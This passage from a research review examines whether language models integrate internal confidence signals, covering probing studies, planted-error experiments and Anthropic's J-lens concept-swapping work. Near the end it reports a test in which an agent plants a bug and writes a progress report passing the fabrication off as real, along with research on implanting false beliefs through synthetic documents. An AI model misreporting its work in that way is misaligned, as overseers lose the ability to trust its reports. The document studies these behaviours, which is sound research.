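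The researchers tested eight reasoning models at both low and high reasoning effort. On average, extended reasoning cut inference loss by 10.9 points but sampling loss by only 3.0. The results for five of the models show how much this varied:

| Player | Sampling loss, low → high effort (points) | Inference loss, low → high effort (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.3 → 6.4 | 15.6 → 1.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9 → 4.1 | 11.4 → 1.2 |
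| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 → 4.6 | 22.8 → 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.6 → 4.8 | 8.8 → 2.5 |
| Grok 3 mini | 6.2 → 4.5 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Humans | 1.5 | 5.8 |

Part of the difference arises because the models had more room to improve their conclusions. At low effort, they lost about 14 points on average through inference and 8 through sampling. But extended reasoning also removed a larger share of the inference loss (nearly four-fifths) than of the sampling loss (less than two-fifths). With extended reasoning, most of the models drew better conclusions than people did, but all eight still chose their evidence less well. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this last difference was not statistically significant.

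In one game, writing out the results helped gpt-oss-20b reach the right conclusion. At low effort, the model wrote that C had shown red twice and answered C. At high effort, it listed all 15 results, worked out that A had shown red on three presses out of four and C on five out of seven, and correctly answered A. A was also more probable than C under Bayes' rule (0.44 against 0.29). But the model had not used Bayes' rule. It picked the button with the highest share of reds. By that method, it would choose a button with one red from a single press over one with nine reds from ten, even though the second would be about 22 times as likely to be the biased one.

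Choosing a button to press calls for the same estimate as naming one at the end. A player who thinks A is the most likely should press A if it is available, and name A if the game stops there. Models that reasoned at length used the estimate well when naming a button but much less well when pressing one. Guiomar and colleagues divided the probability of the button a model pressed by that of the best button available, and extended reasoning raised this ratio from 0.67 to 0.75 on average. Shorter reasoning does not explain the remaining gap, at least in gpt-oss-20b, which wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in the sampling rounds and only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

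This looks like a limit on integration, since a credence should be available for deciding what to find out as well as what to conclude. But a model might have a good estimate of which button is biased and still press another because it has misjudged which press would be most informative. Pressing the button one already suspects is the best strategy in this game, whereas in many other situations it makes sense to test the options one knows least about. The estimate also comes from colours written in the prompt, which the model can count, so the game tests how models use uncertainty about evidence they can read, not whether they can draw on a token probability that never appears in the text.

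## What can be read from internal activations

A model's activations may contain a good estimate of whether it is right even when its text expresses no doubt. Researchers often find such estimates with probes, but a successful probe doesn't establish whether the signal is about the truth of a claim or only about the next token. The signal may also exist at only one position, where later reasoning can't use it. Even if it remains available, the model may not use it, and perhaps only the experimenters who trained the probe do.

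Most of these experiments score a probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Training a model to predict its own success

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) measured two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its proposed answer is right. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer.

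The researchers added a new output to the model to obtain P(IK). They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, the largest model's AUROC was 0.86. Without further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on programming and 0.61 on completing stories.

P(IK) also changed with the evidence in the prompt. The model estimated an 18 per cent chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The figure rose to 78 per cent when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. On mathematics problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones did, and hints meant for a different problem lowered it.

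This is how a credence should behave, but Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with the new output. Their results show that a model can learn to estimate its chances of answering correctly, but not that it had an estimate before this training. Ordinary text generation also doesn't use the new output.

P(IK) may also mostly reflect how hard a question is for any model. In a test of two models trained on different text, one gave an average P(IK) of 0.46 to questions that only it could answer and 0.41 to questions that only the other could. The other model's averages for the same comparison were 0.48 and 0.41. Each model's estimates were therefore only slightly specific to that model.

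### Truth probes and negated sentences

Later researchers usually left the model unchanged and trained a small probe on its activations. Azaria and Mitchell used this method in 2023 to tell true sentences from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with Meta's LLaMA 30B. Their probes, trained on statements about other topics, classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer.

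They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and a set of negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently learned some property that accompanied truth in the original sentences, such as being true and containing no negation.

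Another method, Contrast-Consistent Search, needs no labels. It takes a sentence and its negation, and trains a probe to give them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is close to 0. On Levinstein and Herrmann's datasets, the probes consistently learned only which of the two sentences contained the negation. Their outputs could not have been credences in any case, because training pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the model is. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001.

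Even an accurate, calibrated probe might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing everything the uncle says. These predictions depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them and keeps buying stocks according to his own views. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions from Harding for a pattern of activations to represent something: the pattern must carry information about that thing, the system must use the pattern, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition.

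Later probes have generalised better, at least between similar tasks. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes trained on simple sums also detected arithmetic mistakes inside chains of thought, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Their accuracy was about chance in the early layers and rose sharply from around layer 15.

### Right and wrong answers during reasoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the chains of thought of six open reasoning models at words such as "wait" and trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was right. When tested on the same kind of problem they were trained on, the probes had AUROCs above 0.7, and the best exceeded 0.9. Their calibration error was usually below 0.1.

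For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, probes also transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.83. The same probes scored only 0.63 and 0.56 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on the puzzles transferred better to mathematics, scoring 0.74 to 0.81, but its probabilities were badly calibrated there. If these models have a general signal of correctness, the probes captured only part of it.

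The signal concerns the answer to a whole problem, not just the next token, and it appears before the model writes that answer. A tenth of the way through the reasoning that led to an answer, the Llama probe was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent at its peak. But about 77 per cent of the intermediate answers were correct, so always guessing "correct" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its peak. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence of a signal, because such guessing would not raise it.

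Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to stop the model's reasoning as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer a high enough probability of being right. With a threshold of 0.9, the model wrote 19 per cent fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88.6 per cent. With a threshold of 0.85, it wrote 24 per cent fewer and accuracy fell to 88.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that models encode whether their answers are right but fail to use this information.

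The software made better use of the signal than the model did. But the model had no instruction to save tokens, so it had little reason to skip rechecking its answers. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model was more likely to stop when the probe's score was high, so the model may have used the signal to some extent.

It is also unclear whether later reasoning could have used exactly what the probes read, because Zhang and colleagues probed activations from the last layer, whose output later positions cannot read. The same information may well be present in earlier layers, but only probes of those layers could confirm it.

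### The spread of possible answers

A model partway through a problem may still be able to reach several answers, as the research on forking tokens showed. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether activations reflect this spread. At each token in ten chains of thought by Llama 3.2 3B, they used the same resampling method to estimate the probability of each final answer. They then trained a probe to predict these probabilities from the activations at that token. If $o_a$ is the true probability of answer $a$ and $q_a$ is the probe's prediction, the probe's error is

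$$\sum_a o_a \ln\frac{o_a}{q_a}$$

The probe on Llama's activations had an average error of 0.11 at layer 8. For comparison, predicting 80–20 when the truth is 60–40 gives an error of about 0.10, and predicting 85–15 gives about 0.18. To test how much could be predicted from the text alone, the researchers trained another probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the same text. That probe's error was 0.19, so Llama's activations seemed to contain information about where its reasoning was going that was not in the text.

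The sample was small, and the researchers trained and tested the probes on different tokens from the same chains of thought, so a probe could do well partly by learning how each particular chain unfolds. Gemma's probe had the same advantage, which makes the comparison fairer, but Gemma is a smaller model and may have represented the text less well.

Zur and colleagues also steered Llama towards particular answers. In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10 per cent profit, and the model had to find the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. The right answer is a 3 per cent profit, but the model wrote that it would "calculate the loss" and concluded that there was a 3 per cent loss. Steering could often bring it to the right answer before it wrote "loss", but almost never afterwards. Across the positions in this example, the success of steering correlated at 0.57 with the probability that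 the model would have given the right answer without steering.

This fits the idea that a model is easier to influence before its output is settled, but it is not evidence that the model uses its own indecision. An observer can estimate from the position of a ball on a ridge how likely it is to roll down either side, but nothing in the ball makes that estimate. The spread also differs from a credence because it is about what the model will say rather than what is true. A model that is bound to repeat a popular mistake has almost no spread, although a well-informed agent in its position would have plenty of doubt.

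### Signals before the first word

Several probes from 2026 predict whether the model will succeed before it has written anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used competition problems with data on how well school students had done. Probes on activations at the end of the prompt ranked the problems by difficulty for humans (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) more accurately than by the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64).

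The signal also became harder to read as models reasoned for longer. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B switched from low to high reasoning effort on other mathematics tests, its accuracy rose from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent, but the AUROC of a simple probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information remained, in a more complicated form. One would expect a forecast made before the model's first word to be less accurate when more reasoning follows.

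The model reasoned for longer on problems that humans find harder, even when it reliably solved them. If it had set its effort by its own chance of success, it would have reasoned less on these. Lugoloobi and colleagues built software that used the signal from the activations to choose which of several models should answer each question. On one mathematics test, this matched the best model's accuracy at up to 70 per cent lower cost.

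A probe that predicts success may only be detecting something obvious about the question. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether a program will pass its tests, compared with 0.66 from prompt length. But length is a weak comparison, because a good reader would notice much more. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses stronger comparisons. Its probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76 after 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, but it did not beat every method that used only the visible text. Some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question, which the question's difficulty cannot explain.

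In multiple-choice tests, a probe that seems to detect a judgement about an option may only be detecting that the model is about to write "B". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) therefore uses separate probes for whether each option is correct and for which answer symbol the model will produce.

### Hidden signs of error

The best evidence of isolation would be a signal that clearly marks a mistake while the model continues as if it had made none. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) claims to identify such a signal. A probe applied to Qwen2.5-3B's activations at the end of each solution to a mathematics problem distinguished right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC was only 0.68 for the probability of the model's text and 0.67 for its stated confidence. On a five-point scale, the model's stated confidence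 averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

Results for other models were weaker. On new problems, the AUROC was 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen and 0.81 for a Llama model. The researchers also describe the signal as awareness of errors, which doesn't fit all of their evidence. After only the first step, the probe for the small Qwen model already scored 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a simple classifier using that step's words. There may be no error to detect that early, and the probe could be picking up the difficulty of the problem or an unpromising approach to it. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. Wrong attempts still got higher error scores, but the difference was small for a 14-billion-parameter model, with averages of 0.50 for wrong attempts and 0.45 for right ones.

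Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal to correct the model's mistakes. Removing the "error direction" from the activations raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. Picking the solution with the lowest error score worked less well than a majority vote. Asking the model to retry lowered accuracy by three points, and retrying only the solutions that were actually wrong raised it by one. Blending in activations from a correct solution could reduce accuracy to zero. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

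These failures show that the signal is a poor tool for repairing mistakes, but they do not show that the model ignores it. Removing a person's doubts about a calculation would not correct the calculation, but it might stop her from checking it. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's confidence, how often it abstained changed far more than its accuracy. To test whether the model uses the error signal, Yuan and colleagues would have needed to measure whether it hedged, rechecked or abstained more often as the signal grew stronger. The failure of the blended activations is even weaker evidence that the model ignores the signal, because transplants often fail. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), moving a single state from a chain of thought into a run without one recovered the answer in only 17 per cent of cases for one model and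 28 per cent for another.

### Planted errors

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, had more control over the errors because they planted them. Their problems required two to four steps of arithmetic. They replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, so that the text might give 24 × 3 as 73 or 720, and let the model continue. They then measured how well a probe could detect the planted error, and whether a stronger signal predicted that the error would spoil the final answer:

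| Model | Probe detects the error (AUROC) | Best measure from token probabilities detects it | Probe predicts a spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B, extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

When the researchers left one of the five types of error out of training, the probes still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91. The probes read middle layers at the point where the model was about to continue, so the signal was available where the model could have used it. Yet the four models without extended reasoning wrote 258 solutions each and never hedged. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models chose one of two extremes and were wrong about equally often at both.

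This is a large gap between what a probe can detect and what the models express. It fits Theron's finding that small models' stated confidence hardly fell when they made a mistake. The token probabilities also contained little of the signal, so a model's activations could contain a usable sign of error that its uncertainty about the next word barely reflects.

It is less clear that the models ignored the signal in their calculations. They solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the problems without a planted error, and planted errors lowered this by four to eight percentage points. If the models had carried every error forward, they would have solved almost none. They must often have reached the right answer despite the error, perhaps by recalculating, and the signal may or may not have prompted this. The exception was Qwen3 with extended reasoning, whose accuracy fell from 12.8 to 1.2 per cent.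 But it scored 29.1 per cent on the error-free problems without extended reasoning, so something besides the planted errors was lowering its accuracy.

The near-chance figures in the last column are also weaker evidence than they seem. The signal was strong for almost every planted error, so there was little variation to predict from. There were also few cases to predict, because an error can turn a right answer into a wrong one only on problems the model could otherwise solve. The reported percentages correspond to 86 problems in each condition, and a model could solve at most about 27 of them when no error was planted.

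Goel and colleagues claim only that the signal is decodable, and leave it to future work to test whether the models use it. Such a test would require changing the signal without changing the numbers in the text, then measuring whether the models recheck their steps more or less often.

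## Experiments that change internal representations

When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's confidence, they measured little besides how often it abstained. To test for promiscuity, researchers should change one internal state and measure its effects on many kinds of task. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic came closest to this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They changed how several of the company's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, represented things like countries, languages and numbers. The experiments show what an integrated state in a language model looks like and how to test for one, although none of the states they changed was a degree of confidence.

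### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put the thoughts they reason with into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for patterns of activation that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions, so it alters the final vectors at $t$ and beyond. A table of numbers called the Jacobian matrix records the size of these effects. If raising one number in the residual stream at that layer and position by 0.01 raises a number in a final vector by 0.03, the corresponding entry is 3.

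In any single text, the Jacobian reflects what that text happens to call for as well as the model's general tendency to say certain words. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses this average in place of all the layers after $\ell$. It multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$, rescales the result, and then applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and softmax as usual:

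$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

The result is a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The scores describe what an activation would tend to make the model output across many contexts. They look like token probabilities, but the model may not be about to output any of the listed words.

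Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises that token's score. The J-space consists of the activations formed by adding a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Most of any activation lies outside the J-space, and the part inside it never accounted for more than about 10 per cent of the variance at any layer.

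The researchers number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. They found meaningful words in the J-space only from about layer 38, and after about layer 92 the lens mostly showed the token the model was about to write. They argue that between these layers the J-space resembles the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain. According to that theory, specialised processes run unconsciously and largely in isolation, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can access.

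Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, responded to the paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They argue that a conscious machine would need both global availability, which is close to what Stich meant by integration, and self-monitoring, which includes keeping track of what one does and does not know. They think the J-space meets the criterion for global availability but see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. Integration doesn't depend on whether they are right about consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) cautions that none of the results shows whether Claude feels anything.

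### One concept in many questions

To test what a concept does, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for another. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the J-lens vectors for the original concept and its replacement, and let $V$ be the matrix with these two columns. The researchers calculated how much of each vector the activation contained, $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchanged the two amounts:

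$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two entries in $c$. An activation with 5 units of "France" and 1 of "China" would have 1 of "France" and 5 of "China" after the swap. The rest of the activation would stay the same.

The researchers made the same swap in prompts that asked for different facts about France. After they replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. According to Anthropic, it also gave the yuan as the currency. If the model had kept a separate record of the country for each kind of question, a single edit should not have changed all the answers.

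The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each category and twelve swaps per question. The swap made the right answer for the new item the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent. Success varied widely by category, from 42 of 48 trials with countries to none of 48 with number words. Doubling the size of the change raised the total to 101, but the larger change is more than a simple exchange. In the example above, it would leave the activation with −3 units of "France" and 9 of "China".

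Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model usually gave its original answer, although the answer for the new item often appeared further down its list of likely answers. The researchers suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a form that doesn't match the vectors for single number words. In either case, the model could still have an integrated representation of numbers.

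The results for countries are good evidence that one state can serve several purposes. But the purposes were fairly similar, since the model had to complete a sentence with a stored fact each time. Other experiments in the paper used a wider range of tasks.

### Intermediate steps

Replacing the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6 in the question about the animal that spins webs. The same kind of swap was tested on 50 questions that require the model to work out an unstated intermediate step. It produced the appropriate new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

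The vector for "spider" might contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers worked out the answer from the concept.

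The researchers also tested whether the J-space part of a representation matters more than the rest. For 90 questions, they built a probe for the intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part made up roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they held the concept's J-space content fixed so that swapping the remainder could not affect it, the 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent.

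An arithmetic problem shows more clearly how a state combines with premises in the prompt. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model first represented 21, then 42 and finally 49. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133 (63 × 2 + 7), while replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70 (63 + 7). The effect of 63 therefore depended on which steps remained, and a fixed association between 63 and a single answer could not produce both results.

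The same method changed plans and choices. When Claude had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the J-space contained "fight" before the second line began. Replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. In another task, the model had to repeat or switch its last choice, depending on whether the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". Swapping the representations of "repeat" and "switch" reversed its choice.

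### Automatic skills and stored grammar

If the J-space held everything a model used, these results would say little about the difference between beliefs and subdoxastic states. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for tasks that draw on the same information without using the J-space. They showed Claude a Spanish passage that never mentioned its own language and then swapped "Spanish" for "French":

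| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Writes in Spanish | Writes in Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly all of the model's reports and inferences but had little effect on how it continued the text or detected the foreign sentence. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in every task, so a researcher who only read the J-space might have wrongly concluded that the model used "Spanish" to continue the passage.

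Line breaks provide an even clearer case. When Claude continues a text with lines of fixed width, it must track their length in characters to know where to break them. While it continued one such text, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and replacing any number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties did not move the line break. But when the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there at twenty positions in the text. Claude answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. When asked for the first letter of the number, it answered "F" before the swap and "S" afterwards. The results were similar across eleven passages.

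While Claude is just continuing the text, the character count resembles a stored rule of grammar. It guides a practised skill, and changing the model's explicit representation of the number does not affect that skill. However, one question was enough to let Claude report the character count and reason from it, whereas no question will get an ordinary speaker to reason from rule *r*.

In this respect, the count is closer to the girl's pupils in Hess's experiment, where Stich thought a question would create a new belief. Something similar may happen when Claude reports the count. Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-space as re-encoding information in words that the model represents elsewhere in another form, so the state that controls the line breaks could remain isolated even after the model reports the count.

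Another experiment tested isolation in the opposite direction. The researchers asked Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. The instruction made "python" much more prominent in the J-space but barely changed the output of a probe that detected Python code from the rest of the activations. Real Python code changed the probe's output a great deal. They found the same pattern for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. This resembles Stich's point that believing something about binocular disparity does not put the visual system into the corresponding state. The comparison is loose because imagining something is not believing it, and even a system with fully integrated beliefs should keep track of the code's real language while imagining another.

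### Removing the J-space

The researchers next removed the strongest contents of the J-space by deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the deletion would not simply stop the model from writing its answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify the sentiment of a text, find answers in a passage and judge whether sentences were acceptable English. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its summaries, translations, analogies, sonnets and answers to trivia questions became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose J-space was intact.

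The result for sentence judgements fits Stich's account of grammar well, because the model could apply its knowledge of grammar without the part of its activations it uses for flexible reasoning. This may also help explain why models judge sentences well but describe their grammatical knowledge badly.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but the tasks may also divide by how the model has to answer. In the tasks where performance held up, the model could choose from options or find the answer in the text, while in most of those where it fell, the model had to produce something new. Performance fell even on trivia questions, which need little reasoning. Because the J-lens finds directions that lead to words, deleting those directions might make it harder to prepare an answer even when the task is simple. The swaps are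 better evidence that the J-space has a role in reasoning, because they changed the model's conclusions in specific, predictable ways. The researchers admit that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

On school mathematics problems, deleting the contents of the J-space harmed performance much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This fits Levy and colleagues' account of written reasoning as a store of intermediate results.

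Ordinary next-word prediction also remained fairly good, which suggests that models can compute many of their token probabilities without relying much on the J-space. But the researchers deliberately spared the most likely next words, so the experiment may underestimate how much the J-space contributes.

These experiments used Anthropic's own models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of language models, replicated some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. He describes the replication in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of invited responses.

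### Reporting an injected concept

Researchers can also add a concept to a model's activations and test whether the model notices. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this method in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He told models that he might have inserted a thought and asked whether they detected one. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and correctly named the concept about a fifth of the time.

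Gurnee and colleagues adapted the experiment to test what determines the model's answer. They began Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, so Claude only had to name the concept. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". When they added the J-lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it named that concept in most trials. It did not mention the concept earlier in its reply, so the injection had not just made the model more likely to say the word at any point.

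The researchers also split the model's representations of various concepts into the parts inside and outside the J-space, and swapped each part separately in the experiment where the model thinks of an item and then names it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part, even though the researchers had scaled the two changes to the same size. This is less surprising than the results on reasoning, because the researchers had defined the J-space by its effects on words.

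The J-space also reaches other positions in the text, which matters more for later reasoning. The researchers identified the 1 per cent of attention heads in the relevant layers that were best suited to copying J-space content between positions. Disabling these heads reduced Claude's rate of reporting injected concepts from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. A model therefore seems to have specialised attention heads that carry some of its stored activations forward. If these heads carried its confidence, the model could use it after writing an answer without estimating it again.

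### How far a new belief spreads

Another approach is to train a model to hold a new belief and see how widely it uses that belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in language models and measured how deeply the models seemed to believe them. They tested whether a claim affected answers to questions several steps removed from it, whether it survived challenges and further reasoning, and whether the model represented it internally the same way as things it already knew.

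Stating a claim in a prompt, or editing the model's weights to insert it, did not implant it deeply. Training the model on synthetic documents that treated the claim as true often did, and the model then used it much as it used genuine knowledge. But claims that contradicted basic facts about the world were easier to dislodge, and the model represented them differently from genuine knowledge.

These measures are similar to the tests for integration, especially those that check whether a state is used in unrelated tasks and responds to evidence. However, they do not rule out that training on many documents might have taught the model many separate associations, each of which produces the right answer in its own setting. Swapping a representation while the model is running avoids this problem because the model has no chance to learn new associations. Researchers could combine the two methods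 by implanting a fact through training, changing the model's representation of it, and checking whether all the conclusions that depend on it change too.

Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with ethical principles. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during various tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it to reply with relevant principles. They trained only these reflections, not its behaviour in the tasks. They then tested the model, without asking it to reflect, by having it write a progress report in situations where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself.

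After training, the model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting it as real). When the researchers deleted the J-lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22. The same deletion had no effect on the untrained model. In a second test, with instructions to deceive users, the deletion reversed only part of the improvement. Training what the model would say had therefore also changed its actions, at least partly through representations used for both.

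### Concepts without degrees of confidence

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of one country, language or number with that of another. They did not vary the model's confidence in a single claim and measure the effect on its bets, hedges or plans, so they did not test whether the degree of a state makes a difference.

In their closest experiment, the researchers created ambiguous inputs by blending the initial vectors for two countries and putting the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They varied the proportions for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activations reflected the mixture fairly faithfully, so a 60–40 blend looked different from a 90–10 one. From about layer 38, where the J-space becomes meaningful, the activations were usually close to those for one country or the other. Even when the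 mixture was most ambiguous, the model tended to settle on one country in some sentences and the other in the rest. This split was sharper in the J-space than outside it.

If the J-space treated uncertainty about facts in the same way, it would be a poor place to store a credence. A model that was 60 per cent sure of Paris and one that was 90 per cent sure would both represent only "Paris", so neither could use its level of confidence to decide on a bet. But a blend of two words is less like uncertainty about a fact than like a badly printed word that a reader sees as either "Austria" or "Australia". A reader who has settled on "Austria" may still wonder whether the writer meant Australia.

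Dehaene and Naccache's theory does not rule out graded contents either. They predict that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, but allow its intensity to vary after that. They also suggest that the uneven pattern of activity in the J-space is what one would expect from a system that imitates discrete symbols. Such a system might represent uncertainty with a word like "probably" or "unlikely" while keeping the concept of Paris at full strength.

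The J-lens is not well suited to finding a credence of this kind. It gives a list of words without showing how they are related. If it listed "Paris", "London" and "unlikely", a researcher could not tell which city the model represented as unlikely. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that the lens has no vector for a concept that takes more than one token to name. A number such as 0.73, or a direction that meant "more likely to be true", could be hard to find this way even if the model used it constantly.

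The results contain some traces of gradation. When Claude had to think of an item such as a sport and name it, the order of the candidates in the J-lens closely matched the order of their next-token scores, and the match improved in later layers. When it silently counted the characters in a line of 40, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43 and other nearby numbers. These lists could reflect uncertainty that the model can use in reasoning, or they could just be a side effect of similar words having similar vectors. The researchers did not change the strength of the alternatives to see whether the model became more cautious.

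A remark in the paper's appendix suggests that token probabilities take their final form outside the J-space. The researchers left out the last layer when calculating the lens for Sonnet 4.5 because including it sometimes produced noisier lists. They speculate that this layer may specialise in calibrating the next-token prediction. If so, part of the probabilities' accuracy would come from a stage whose output no later reasoning can use, even if earlier layers had a usable estimate.

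The J-space also has limited room. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at any point, and only one or two at a single layer. It could not hold a separate degree of confidence for everything the model knows. Confidence might enter the J-space only when a task requires it, as the character count does, so its absence during ordinary writing would not show that it was isolated.

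The best hint of such monitoring comes from mistakes that the researchers planted. When they began Claude's reply with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, words like "false", "despite" and "although" appeared in the J-space immediately afterwards. They also began replies with an option that Claude had previously rejected on a matter of opinion. A prominent "BUT" then appeared in the J-space, yet Claude went on to defend the choice in 88 per cent of cases. But it nearly always corrected itself or stopped after factual errors and mistaken claims about other people's preferences. The words may have prompted the corrections, or some other signal that the model had made a mistake may have caused both. Gurnee and colleagues did not remove the words to see whether the corrections stopped.
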